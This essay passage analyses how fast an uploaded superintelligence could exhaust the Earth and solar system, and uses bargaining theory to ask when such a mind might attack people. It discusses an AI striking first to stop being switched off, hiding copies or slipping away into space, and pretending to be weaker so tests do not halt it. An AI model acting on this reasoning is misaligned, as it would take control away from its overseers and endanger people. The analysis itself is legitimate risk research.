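Binder says the one-year figure agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) repeats the one-year figure. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026) gives doubling times of four to eight months with faster methods, such as using cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long.

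Uploads might not manage this at first. Binder assumes that an artificial worker needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An upload would need a thousand times as many if the estimate for spiking neurons is right. Binder concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall quickly.

One reader of Binder's first post suspected that advanced chips would delay everything else, because their supply chain is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the equipment to delay the rest. He may be right about steelworks and power stations, but uploads need computers to run on, and those would still be delayed if chip production doubled more slowly than everything else.

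Nobody has to grow as fast as possible, either. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series, and the person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder and Moorhouse also discussed why competition would make restraint unstable. Stopping uploads from copying themselves is difficult for much the same reason.

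### The design work

Leitl's estimate of a few days counts from when the first machine is ready to copy itself. Bradbury objected on 12 May that the superintelligence would first have to work out how to turn raw material into computronium that suited it. There are 10¹⁴⁸ ways to arrange atoms in a cubic nanometre, and even the most advanced mind could explore only a tiny fraction of them in a few days.

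That number makes the task look harder than it is. There are about as many ways to fill a line with a hundred or so letters and spaces, and people write such lines without trying the alternatives. Leitl answered that computronium doesn't have to be optimal to be very useful, and that the constraints almost determine the design. He thought engineers could make it with 2002 technology after about a decade of research. Nobody has done so in the 24 years since, either because it was harder than he thought or because nobody tried hard enough.

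A superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments, however fast it thought. Suppose human engineers would need ten years to build an assembler, with eight years spent thinking and two waiting for samples to grow and machines to run. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about three days but still wait two years, unless good simulations let it skip some of the tests.

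The length of Stross's window also depends on which technologies are invented first. Bradbury pointed out in August 1999 that chemists might learn to make computers out of self-assembling molecules before anybody built a general assembler. People would then have enough hardware to run uploads, but no easy way to convert the solar system. If the assembler came first, he expected superintelligence to precede uploading. In Stross's scenario uploads come first, so his window includes the time the uploads take to invent the assembler.

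Bradbury thought that taking planets apart would be slow without an assembler. In *Self-replicating factories*, Bradbury (1999) recalled that a 1980 NASA study had outlined factories that could copy themselves using ordinary-sized parts, though their number would double slowly. He had also claimed that if silicon-wafer production kept growing at its current rate, humanity could surround the Sun with microprocessors within 300 years. A list member named Hal replied that extrapolating from nineteenth-century horse use would give a shell of horse manure in a few hundred years. Bradbury acknowledged the problems with extrapolation but thought people could use far more computing than transport.

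### Heat on the Earth

Almost all the energy a computer uses turns into heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher (2026) calculates that releasing extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm it by about 0.7°C. The same method gives the warming from an industry whose power use keeps doubling from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts.

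| Doublings from today | Power used, in watts | Heat per square metre of the Earth | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 1 watt | 0.3°C |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10 watts | 2°C |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 40 watts | 8°C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 320 watts | over 50°C |

After thirteen doublings, industry would release about as much heat as the planet receives from sunlight, and few people would survive until then. The table leaves out effects such as extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse. The climate would be seriously disrupted within eight to ten years if industry doubled every year, or in about three years if it doubled every four months.

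By then, the builders would have used hardly any of the Earth's matter. Even if each kilowatt of computing needed a hundred kilograms of machinery, ten doublings would use less than a billionth of the planet's mass. The builders would also have plenty of fuel. Drescher estimates that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That would last about three million years at the power used after thirteen doublings.

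Builders could avoid most of the extra heat by using sunlight that already falls on the Earth, since most of it turns into heat anyway. But at the 100 kilowatts per hectare assumed for the farmer's field, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply only about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is a little over six doublings of today's power use, and crops would run short well before the sixth. An upload that did all its building on the Earth would therefore have to either warm the planet or take land that people need.

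Leitl expected the transformation of the surface to run mainly on fuel already there, and thought living things and the top few metres of soil contained enough. He suggested that a superintelligence might knock people out and cocoon them, to keep them alive or to upload them. He said most people without such protection would die within hours or days.

Freitas studied how fast self-copying machines could convert all living matter on the Earth. He found that machines that doubled every hundred seconds could in theory do it in about two hours if heat were no obstacle. But they would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they made. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to take around twenty months. By his formula, completing just the final doubling in three days would heat the surface to roughly 250°C, about the temperature at which wood can catch fire.

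Leitl's figure of a few days is therefore too short for transforming the whole surface, unless the machines waste far less energy than Freitas assumed. A superintelligence could still transform one valley in that time, because the heat would spread into the surrounding air. Even if transforming the whole surface took twenty months, the slower pace would not protect people who depend on the plants.

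### Which planet first

In space, builders can get rid of more heat by adding radiators. They can also use far more sunlight than reaches the Earth, if they have enough material to catch it.

In the journal *Science* in 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson discussed dismantling Jupiter to build a shell around the Sun that would harvest all its energy, according to *HISTORY*, a note Bradbury (1999) wrote for somebody at National Public Radio. Bradbury adds that a simplified version of the idea was on the air within weeks. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) think a swarm of separate collectors is more realistic than the solid sphere many people picture, because a swarm can be made of ordinary materials and doesn't have to be strong.

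Jupiter is a difficult place to start. To take a planet apart completely, somebody has to lift every piece of it against the gravity of the rest. For a planet of mass *M* and radius *R* with the same density throughout, the energy needed is

*E* = 3*GM*² / 5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The table compares this with the Sun's output. The last column assumes, as Armstrong and Sandberg do for Mercury, that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting.

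| Planet | Energy to take it apart, in joules | Time at the Sun's whole output | Time with these losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 79 minutes | 1.6 days |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 1 week | 7 months |
| Uranus and Neptune | 2.9 × 10³⁴ | 2.4 years | 72 years |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ | 18 years | 560 years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | 5,200 years |

Stross's third premise holds for converting the whole solar system, which is what he spoke of. Even builders who already controlled all of the Sun's power would need centuries to take apart Jupiter and Saturn, unless they found another source of energy. Bradbury thought they might fuse the two planets' hydrogen. But this delay would do little to protect people on the Earth. With all of the Sun's power, the builders would have enough energy to take the Earth apart within months, though removing the waste heat would probably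 take longer.

Bradbury expected builders to wait until late to use the Earth, for other reasons. Diamond and similar materials require carbon, so he put carbon-rich bodies first. He started with Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and Triton, which orbits Neptune, followed by Uranus and everything farther out. He put iron cores last. Differences in gravity partly support this order. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes 63 million joules, compared with about 9 million for Mercury, 3.5 million for Titan and 1 million for Triton, though cargo from either moon would also have to escape its planet.

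The outer solar system is slow to exploit for a different reason, its distance. On the path that uses the least energy, cargo takes about six years to reach the Earth's orbit from Saturn and about 31 years from Neptune. Neptune gets a nine-hundredth as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, so builders there would have to bring a power source or have power beamed to them.

In September 1999, Bradbury estimated that dismantling Uranus, Neptune and Pluto would take at least 12 years, even if the builders used all the power available, which he thought they probably wouldn't. He expected them to build with iron, silicon and aluminium at first and switch to diamond much later. He had spent that summer planning to dismantle Mercury because it was the better source of power. He could still put Titan near the top of his list in 2002 because the outer planets were the better source of carbon,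 which diamond is made of.

His estimate of a thousand years is harder to defend. He based it only on the general point that no superintelligence can break the laws of physics. Those laws make converting the whole solar system slow, but his own minimum for converting three outer planets was only 12 years.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *SPACE*, Bradbury (1999) defended a claim that builders could dismantle Mercury in 11 days. Mercury is small and close to the Sun, so they would have weak gravity and strong sunlight. Solar collectors in space would beam power to the planet, where electromagnetic launchers would launch material into space for more collectors. Bradbury thought the speed would depend on how thin the collectors were and how long they took to reach the far side of the Sun.

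Travel time alone makes 11 days implausible for a complete swarm. A collector would have to average about 190 kilometres per second, four times Mercury's own speed, to get halfway round the planet's orbit in that time. Builders might dismantle Mercury with collectors that stayed on Mercury's side of the Sun, but they would have to deal with the heat. Leitl raised this objection at once. Three years later the two men had switched positions, with Leitl arguing that the work would take days and Bradbury asking for patience.

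Bradbury's unpublished analysis inspired a slower plan by Armstrong and Sandberg. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe, and they imagined future humans with automated machines rather than uploads. The builders begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They take five years to turn material from the planet into collectors and put these into orbit. Half of Mercury's material is suitable. The plan takes 31 years and 85 days, and the planet loses most of its mass in the last four years.

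A rough calculation from their figures shows how such a small start could be enough. Each square metre at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9,000 watts, so the first square kilometre of collectors receives 9 billion. A third of this becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power, 300 million watts, goes into lifting material. This can launch about 33 kilograms every second, or 5.3 billion kilograms in five years. Half of this material becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, which cover about 670 square kilometres.

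So the area grows about 670-fold in each five-year cycle. Surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which would take a little under six cycles, or about 29 years. This is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's answer. Starting with a hundred square kilometres instead of one would save less than four years.

Not everyone thinks dismantling Mercury would be worth the energy. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports that the *Forbes* writer Alex Knapp, with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, calculated that collectors would take 174 years to gather as much energy as the work used. Collectors that supplied a millionth of the Sun's output would take about that long to provide the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed. A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency would provide them in four hours, so the long wait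 is a reason not to stop at a small swarm.

The five-year processing time is the least certain assumption in Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year estimate. They chose it to be cautious, and it accounts for most of the 31 years. If processing took six months, the same rough calculation gives about four and a half years for the whole project, and if it took one month, about 15 months. The start date is even less certain than the processing time. The 31 years begin only when the builders have both artificial intelligence and self-copying machines, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as plausible within "the next few millennia".

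Heat is probably the biggest weakness in the plan. Only a tenth of the power that reaches Mercury lifts material, and the rest breaks chemical bonds or goes to waste. If half of the rest turned into heat on the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 11,000°C to radiate it away, which is twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention worries about cooling the core, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises this part of their paper.

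When Leitl pressed him on the same problem, Bradbury (1999) gave several answers in *Planetary Dismantlement*. Builders could put radiators on top of tall diamond stalks, let the planet melt, which would make the material easier to separate, or launch the material while it was hot. A kilogram of rock launched a thousand degrees hotter than it began carries away about a million joules. Lifting an average kilogram off Mercury takes about 5.5 million joules, so launchers that wasted a tenth of their power would leave only about 0.6 million joules of heat behind.

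On these numbers, hot cargo could carry away all the heat that launching produces, if the builders did most of the processing in space. The heat therefore rules out heavy industry on Mercury's surface at this pace, but not the whole project.

The finished swarm would also need constant steering. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) reports work by the astronomer Brian Lacki indicating that collectors in an unmaintained swarm begin to collide after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star they cover. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, collisions would begin after about 24 years in a swarm covering 1% of the Sun and after about three months in a complete one. Each collision produces fragments that can destroy other collectors. Builders who could put that many collectors in place could presumably steer them too.

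Builders would also have to make the computers that the collectors power. Bradbury thought Mercury or the Moon had enough mass for processors that could use the Sun's entire output, provided that the one chosen contained enough of the right elements. The radiators would need far more mass. Getting rid of all that heat at about room temperature takes 8 × 10²³ square metres of radiator. At Bradbury's figure of about one kilogram per square metre, the radiators would weigh two and a half times as much as Mercury. Builders would need less radiator area if the computers worked at higher temperatures. Otherwise, they would have to take material from another planet as well.

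### How the sunlight would go

A swarm at Mercury's distance would come between the Earth and the Sun, as would the inner shells of a Matrioshka brain. The fraction of sunlight the Earth lost would roughly equal the fraction of the Sun the swarm covered. A complete swarm would leave the Earth dark unless the builders accepted the drawbacks of leaving a gap.

Drescher calculates that under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, sunlight on the Earth would stay essentially normal through year 27 of construction, then drop by a few per cent in year 28. Most of the loss would come in the last two or three years.

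The same thing happens in the puzzle about a lily pond, in which the lilies double every day and cover the pond on day 30. They cover only half of it on day 29. In the rough calculation for Mercury, the collectors' area doubles about every six months, so they block about 0.1% of the sunlight five years before completion, 1.6% three years before, 6% two years before, and 25% one year before.

By Drescher's method, a 1.6% loss of sunlight would eventually cool the Earth by about one degree, a 6% loss by more than four, and a 25% loss by about twenty. The cooling from a 6% loss is close to the difference between today and the last ice age. The oceans would slow the cooling at first, but crops also need light, and most would fail before the swarm was finished. In complete darkness, Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans to take centuries to freeze.

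Astronomers would notice factories on Mercury long before the Sun dimmed, but people might not be able to do much about the project. When the Sun had dimmed by 1.6%, the builders would have about a hundred billion times as much power as humanity uses today. Anyone who wanted to bargain with them would have to start decades earlier, when the project was only a few square kilometres of panels.

Thinner collectors would give people less warning. Armstrong and Sandberg's design spreads half of Mercury around the Sun at 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Drescher points out that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with supporting struts, would need only about 10²¹ kilograms, or about 0.3% of the planet. Builders who used such a film could block almost all of our sunlight while Mercury looked much the same. They would also finish sooner, because each kilogram they launched would return far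 more power.

### The estimates compared

Most of these estimates cover only the time after the necessary machines exist. Stross's window also includes the time uploads need to invent those machines, which could easily be longer than the construction itself. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long the invention would take.

After that, the estimates for heat and sunlight matter most to people on Earth, because the heat or the loss of sunlight would kill them long before the builders ran out of planets. These estimates suggest that people would have between a few years and about three decades once machines could do all the work. The shorter estimates below are not impossible, but they depend on assemblers that nobody knows how to build and on a way to get rid of the heat.

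| Estimate | What the builders do | Main assumptions | Resulting window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitl, May 2002 | Transform the Earth's surface | Self-copying machines exist, nobody resists, and heat is no obstacle | Days |
| Bradbury, July 1999 | Dismantle Mercury | Assemblers exist and the builders can remove the heat | 11 days |
| Bradbury, August 1999 | Build computers equal to 10²⁵ brains | Assemblers exist | Weeks to months |
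| Freitas, 2000 | Convert all living matter | Self-copying machines exist and warming stays near 4°C | About 20 months |
| Binder's doubling time of 4 to 8 months | Warm the Earth by about 8°C | Full automation, improved methods, and power that doesn't come from sunlight on the Earth | 3 to 7 years, after a changeover |
| Binder's doubling time of a year | Warm the Earth by about 8°C | The same, but with today's methods | 10 years, after a changeover |
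| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013 | Dismantle Mercury and surround the Sun | Full automation and five years to process material | 31 years, about 27 of them with normal sunlight |
| Bradbury, September 1999 | Surround the Sun with microprocessors | No assemblers, and silicon-wafer production keeps growing at its 1999 rate | Up to 300 years |
| Bradbury, May 2002 | Convert the solar system, leaving the Earth's core until late | Moving material between planets is slow | At least 1,000 years |

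## Whether conflict would wait for scarcity

Even if uploads took decades to run short of computers and planets, an uploaded superintelligence might harm people before then. Stross's unstated fourth premise is that scarcity would be its only motive for harm, which would rule this out. Den Otter gave another motive, which is that people could switch it off or create a rival. Whether people are safe in the early years therefore also depends on how long they can threaten the superintelligence and how long it needs them.

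A newly uploaded superintelligence would at first need people who have not been uploaded, because somebody has to run the power stations and repair the chip factories. Copies of an engineer could take over the design work immediately, but they couldn't replace a broken pump without robots.

People could threaten an uploaded superintelligence for as long as they could reach its hardware or build something to match it. In a reply to Corbin on 12 May 2002, Bradbury imagined a new AI filling every available computer and having to spread faster than people could unplug them. Two days later, in another reply to him, Bradbury argued that a very advanced mind would have to keep its hardware close together, because signals can't travel faster than light, and that people would notice the power it drew and the heat it gave off. He thought it might escape notice by using 1% of the processing time of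 every computer on the planet.

The decision rule shows why the order of events matters. Suppose the superintelligence is indifferent to people, so *v* is 0. The resources it could gain from them, *g*, are worth 0 while computing is plentiful and 10 once it is scarce. Removing the danger they pose, *s*, is worth 8 while they can threaten the superintelligence and 0 once they can't. The downside of attacking, *c*, is 12 while the superintelligence depends on their labour and 3 once it doesn't.

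| Order of events | When attacking starts to pay |
|---|---|
| It stops needing people before anything else changes | At once, while computing is plentiful (8 > 3) |
| People lose the power to threaten it, it stops needing them, then computing runs short | When computing runs short (10 > 3) |
| People lose the power to threaten it, computing runs short, then it stops needing them | When it stops needing them, some time after the shortage begins (10 > 3) |
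| Computing runs short before anything else changes | When computing runs short (18 > 12) |

With these numbers, Stross's early period is unsafe only if the superintelligence stops needing people while they can still hurt it. That seems quite plausible. An upload might protect itself against unplugging fairly soon by hiding copies in many data centres, but people could keep trying to create rivals as long as they had computers and brain scanners. Robots might be doing all the work while people still had that equipment.

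### Why people might attack first

The argument so far has assumed that people wait to see whether the superintelligence attacks. They might prefer to fight while they could still win. War destroys things, so there is usually some division of the resources that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep the terms it agrees to now.

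Suppose people and a superintelligence share resources worth 1 in each of two periods. If people fight now, they have a 0.7 chance of winning everything in both periods, but they lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to them. If the superintelligence loses nothing by fighting, it can expect 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

If people wait, their chance of winning falls to 0.25. A war in the second period would then be worth only 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 to them, so the superintelligence can prevent one by conceding 0.15. Even if it gives them everything in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 to them. That is less than the 1.3 they expect from attacking in the first period, so they attack.

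Both sides would do better if people got 1 in the first period and 0.35 in the second, leaving 0.65 for the superintelligence. But when the second period came, the superintelligence could expect 0.75 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.65. People can see this in advance and won't accept a promise that it will.

Conflict can start without either side being cruel or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. In March 1999, den Otter wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until he himself could transcend. Den Otter wanted to stop others from getting so far ahead that he would have to live on their terms.

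A superintelligence that saw the attack coming might strike first. It would get at least 0.85 over the two periods if people let it grow in peace, but could expect only 0.6 if they attacked. If striking first would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, it could expect 0.8 by doing so. It would then rather strike first than be attacked, though it would still prefer peace to either.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. The side that is weak for now can offer everything it has today, plus whatever it could credibly give up later. In the example, the superintelligence could never credibly give up more than 0.25 later, since it could get the other 0.75 by fighting. Peace would then be worth at most 1.25 to people, which is less than 1.3. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause such breakdowns. If people's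 chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the superintelligence would have to concede 0.4, and peace could be worth 1.4.

If an upload's copies doubled every month, power would shift much faster than it usually does between states. Slower growth would give people less reason to fight at any particular moment, but they would still end up weak.

Giving a superintelligence computers would be unlikely to keep the peace, because they would make it stronger. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. A rising power can sometimes reassure its neighbours by handing over part of its new strength. An upload might give up some of its chips, or let inspectors limit its copies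 if they could find every copy.

There are reasons to doubt that people would attack. The example treats them as a single player, but those who could shut down an upload's computers might be earning a fortune from the upload. Historical evidence for preventive war is also mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that German fear of Russia's growth was enough on its own to cause the war of 1914. He suspects it made German leaders more willing to risk a war that had other causes too.

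### When the future is richer

The example keeps resources at 1 in both periods, but an economy run by uploads might grow enormously. Suppose resources grow to 100 in the second period. Whether this makes war more likely depends on what people want.

If they always want more, a war now is worth 0.7 × 101 − 0.1 = 70.6 to them, so they would prefer peace only if they expected at least 69.6 of the 100 later. When the future was worth only 1, they needed 0.3 of it, or 30%. Growth has therefore more than doubled the share that the superintelligence must promise, but it would concede about 25%.

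If people want 1 in each period and have no use for more, a war is still worth only 1.3 to them. For peace to be worth as much, they need to expect 0.3 later, which is 0.3% of the total. A superintelligence that could be trusted to leave them even 1% would give them everything they wanted.

A selfish superintelligence might not leave people who haven't been uploaded 1%. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) grants that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people. But an AI that doesn't need, fear or care about people still loses a little by leaving them anything. With growth, an AI needs less affection or fear to provide for people, but growth doesn't create either motive.

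### Fear of a surprise attack

Commitment problems can arise even if nobody is growing stronger. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a fair fight. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter either from breaking a promise of peace, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

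If *p*<sub>f</sub> is one side's chance of winning when it strikes first, *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance when it is attacked, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> the two sides' costs of war as a share of what they are fighting over, no peaceful division is stable when

*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose people would beat an upload 90% of the time if they attacked first, but only 50% of the time if it did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what they were fighting over by going to war. The 40-point advantage of attacking first is greater than their combined loss of 20%, so at least one side would be tempted to attack whatever the terms of peace. If people could still win 80% of the time after a surprise attack, the advantage would be only 10 points, and peace would be possible.

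*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that people's ability to turn off a superintelligent AI would be its main reason to take over. Mohseni, by contrast, wants people to keep the ability to penalize AI, because it may be the only leverage they have left once AI no longer needs their labour. The two positions are compatible because the effect of an off switch depends on when people could use it. A superintelligence has a reason to attack if attacking would disable the switch, but it would be deterred if people could still use the switch afterwards.

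*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar standoff, in which people either trust a machine or try to shut it down, and the machine either cooperates or fights. If the machine does at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, there is no stable peace. The machine has more reason to fight if it expects a shutdown, so people's suspicion can make a fight more likely.

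Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed striking first gave a great advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. The temptation seems more likely to turn other quarrels into wars. An upload and its owners could probably live with the danger for years, until a dispute over wages or copying made one side nervous.

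### Needing people and being in no hurry

A superintelligence that depended on people would harm itself by killing them. Mohseni uses *θ* for the fraction of its output that an AI could keep up without human cooperation. A selfish AI would pay at most the remaining fraction, 1 − *θ*, to keep people working. If people need a share *x* of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, dependence can protect their standard of living only while

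1 − *θ* > *x*

Suppose people need 10% of what they and the AI produce together. An AI that could produce 60% of that output alone would give people up to 40% for their help, so a deal is possible. If it could produce 95% alone, it would give them at most 5%, and they would become poorer even if they kept their jobs. Making the AI a million times more capable wouldn't change whether a deal is possible, because its output with people and its output without them would grow by the same factor.

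Dependence also protects some people much better than others. If an upload could buy electricity from any of twenty similar towns, the towns would undercut one another until each got barely enough to make selling worthwhile. The only maker of an essential chip could demand far more and would not have to share it. Dependence may not last, either. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

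*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which AI systems' dependence on people only delays the killing. The AI systems win a war and keep the survivors comfortable while quietly building an economy that robots can run. The survivors no longer have the power to investigate, so they don't notice. The AI systems then harvest living things, including people, for materials and fuel. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility rather than a prediction, but it shows how a superintelligence that still needed people might have reason to seem friendly.

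Even a superintelligence that intended to take everything could lose little by waiting. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that delaying the settlement of space loses only a tiny fraction of what the universe offers, since its resources will last for billions of years. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay. He was advising humanity, but a superintelligence with long-term plans could reason in the same way. If the resources it wants will last ten billion years, it would lose one part in a hundred million of them by waiting a century. If attacking now would add even a one-in-a-million risk of its own destruction, the expected loss from attacking would be a hundred times larger.

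But this argument could also favour an attack. A one-in-a-million chance that people would destroy the superintelligence while it waited would matter a hundred times more than the delay. So a patient mind would have to compare the danger of fighting people now with the danger of living beside them. If it was growing safer every year, it would probably wait, perhaps until it could attack without risk. An impatient mind would care less about the distant future, and a century might seem very long to an upload that experienced it as a hundred thousand years.

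### Leaving instead of fighting

A vulnerable superintelligence could also move away. When Corbin suggested that a new AI should quickly expand its influence on Earth, Bradbury answered that its best course was to survive by getting as far as possible from anyone who might destroy it. Corbin thought getting into space would be much harder than spreading across the ground, but Bradbury replied that the AI would only have to launch a small amount of matter. If it could land a tiny self-copying robot on a nearby asteroid, it could send improved designs by radio or laser until the colony could improve itself.

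Bradbury calculated that an asteroid one kilometre in size might hold computers equal to 4.2 × 10²⁰ human brains, before allowing for power and cooling. He used the volume of a sphere one kilometre in radius, so an asteroid one kilometre across would provide an eighth of that, which would still be billions of times the capacity of all living human brains combined.

In the decision rule, leaving lowers *s* without a war, so it would appeal to a superintelligence that wants only to be safe. But the superintelligence would need its own power supply and factories in space. Once it had those, it would no longer depend on people, but they might still be able to reach it. That period could be dangerous, so the superintelligence might keep its preparations secret.

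Leaving wouldn't necessarily spare people on Earth, either. In a message that Corbin reposted, Leitl agreed that a superintelligence would have to go into space, because a planet's surface would limit its growth. He still expected most unprotected people to die as it transformed the Earth. A superintelligence that had left might also worry that somebody on Earth would create another one, which could follow it.

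### Trade and legal rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose making peace more profitable. They argue that present law traps people and company-owned AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would be better off at peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect to be switched off or reprogrammed, so it has a reason to resist. The more it resists, the more reason people have to shut it down.

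Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal penalties would do little, because the systems already expect to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also don't think a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems grew more powerful, and because such a right helps one side only at the other's expense. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. A contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue, but ordinary trade might achieve something similar. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a deadly disease. If both sides expected to make many such bargains, each would lose a great deal by destroying the other.

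*Against Coercion* calls for a stronger property right, under which an AI would own the computers it runs on and nobody could ever take them away. This would address the AI's fear of shutdown more directly, but the AI would still have to believe that people would respect the right, which is the difficulty Salib and Goldstein raise.

Mohseni objects that rights to trade prevent conflict only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Suppose an AI could gain 50 by seizing people's property, or 5 a year by trading with them. Trade is worth more if the AI expects it to last longer than ten years. But if the gains from trade halve every year because the AI needs people less and less, they will never total more than 10, and the AI would do better to seize the property at once.

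Salib and Goldstein offer a partial answer based on comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating theatre. People might likewise have something to sell long after AI could do every job better. Mohseni replies that this shows people's help has some value, but not that it is worth as much as the resources they need to live well. Salib and Goldstein also exclude the most powerful systems from their argument, as these might neither need people nor fear them. An uploaded superintelligence could become such a system, so enforceable rights seem more useful for an early upload that still has something to lose in court.

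Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This would be true if the AI wanted nothing they had and they couldn't hurt it. This is why, in the second row of the table of orders above, peace lasts until computing runs short, even though the superintelligence has already stopped needing people.

### Several uploads at once

Most of these arguments are about a single superintelligence. If there were several uploads, each would have to worry about the others as well as about people, and any upload that fell behind would have the same reason to attack early that people have in the two-period example.

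Den Otter wanted to prevent this by having a small group upload at the same moment. In their March 1999 exchange, Mike Lorrey objected that somebody had to be first, and suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter answered that such a test would catch only bad liars, that rich candidates could bribe the investigators or refuse to take part, and that even the kindest person's ethics might change unpredictably after uploading. He trusted nobody, so he proposed that the group's members sign a contract, pool their money and brainpower, and transcend together.

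A simultaneous start wouldn't keep the members equal for long. If one upload's computing doubled every 30 days and another's every 33 days, the first would have more than twice as much after a year. Even a short delay could matter, since an upload running a thousand times faster than a human could do nearly six weeks of thinking in an hour's head start. In December, den Otter suggested that people might instead gradually replace their brains with hardware, which he thought would avoid many of the risks of synchronised uploading. That would make a sudden lead less likely, but somebody could still upgrade faster than everyone else.

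Rival uploads could protect unuploaded people or endanger them. An upload that cared about people might defend them, as den Otter hoped the altruists in his group would, and selfish uploads might compete to hire them. Mohseni calculates that this competition could raise people's share to no more than their help was worth, so it would stop protecting them once nobody needed their help. If the uploads fought each other, they might also kill people they weren't targeting.

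The first war might start before anyone has been uploaded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. A government that expected its neighbour to upload a brilliant strategist next year would face a similar choice. It might bomb the laboratory while computers were still plentiful and no uploads were using them.

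### What people could do with the time

People could upload themselves during Stross's window, which would leave fewer dependent on the goodwill of minds they couldn't match. But newcomers would start far behind the first uploads, and a superintelligence that feared rivals might not wait for millions of them to arrive. Some people would also refuse to upload or be unable to afford it.

People could also try to agree with the superintelligence on who owns what. Mohseni argues that any mechanism for holding AI to an agreement is most likely to work if people build it while they can still stop AI development, because the terms of a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power. Somebody must also enforce the agreement once the AI is more powerful, and if the enforcer is another superintelligence, people have to trust that one instead.

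The third use of the time would be to find out what the superintelligence intended. Asking it would not settle the question because, as Fearon points out, rivals often have reasons to lie about their strength or their willingness to fight. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than Russia's leaders believed. They couldn't prove it without revealing how they planned to win, and the Russians refused to compromise.

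Tests might not work much better. In Mohseni's model, people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, so a capable AI has a reason to pretend to be weaker, whether or not it is friendly. If it values being allowed to continue at 100 and the tests catch 90% of pretenders, it gains by pretending as long as the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 10. An upload that hid its abilities might therefore be planning an attack, or might only be afraid that people would switch it off. Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone, so that a friendly one has less to fear from revealing its abilities.

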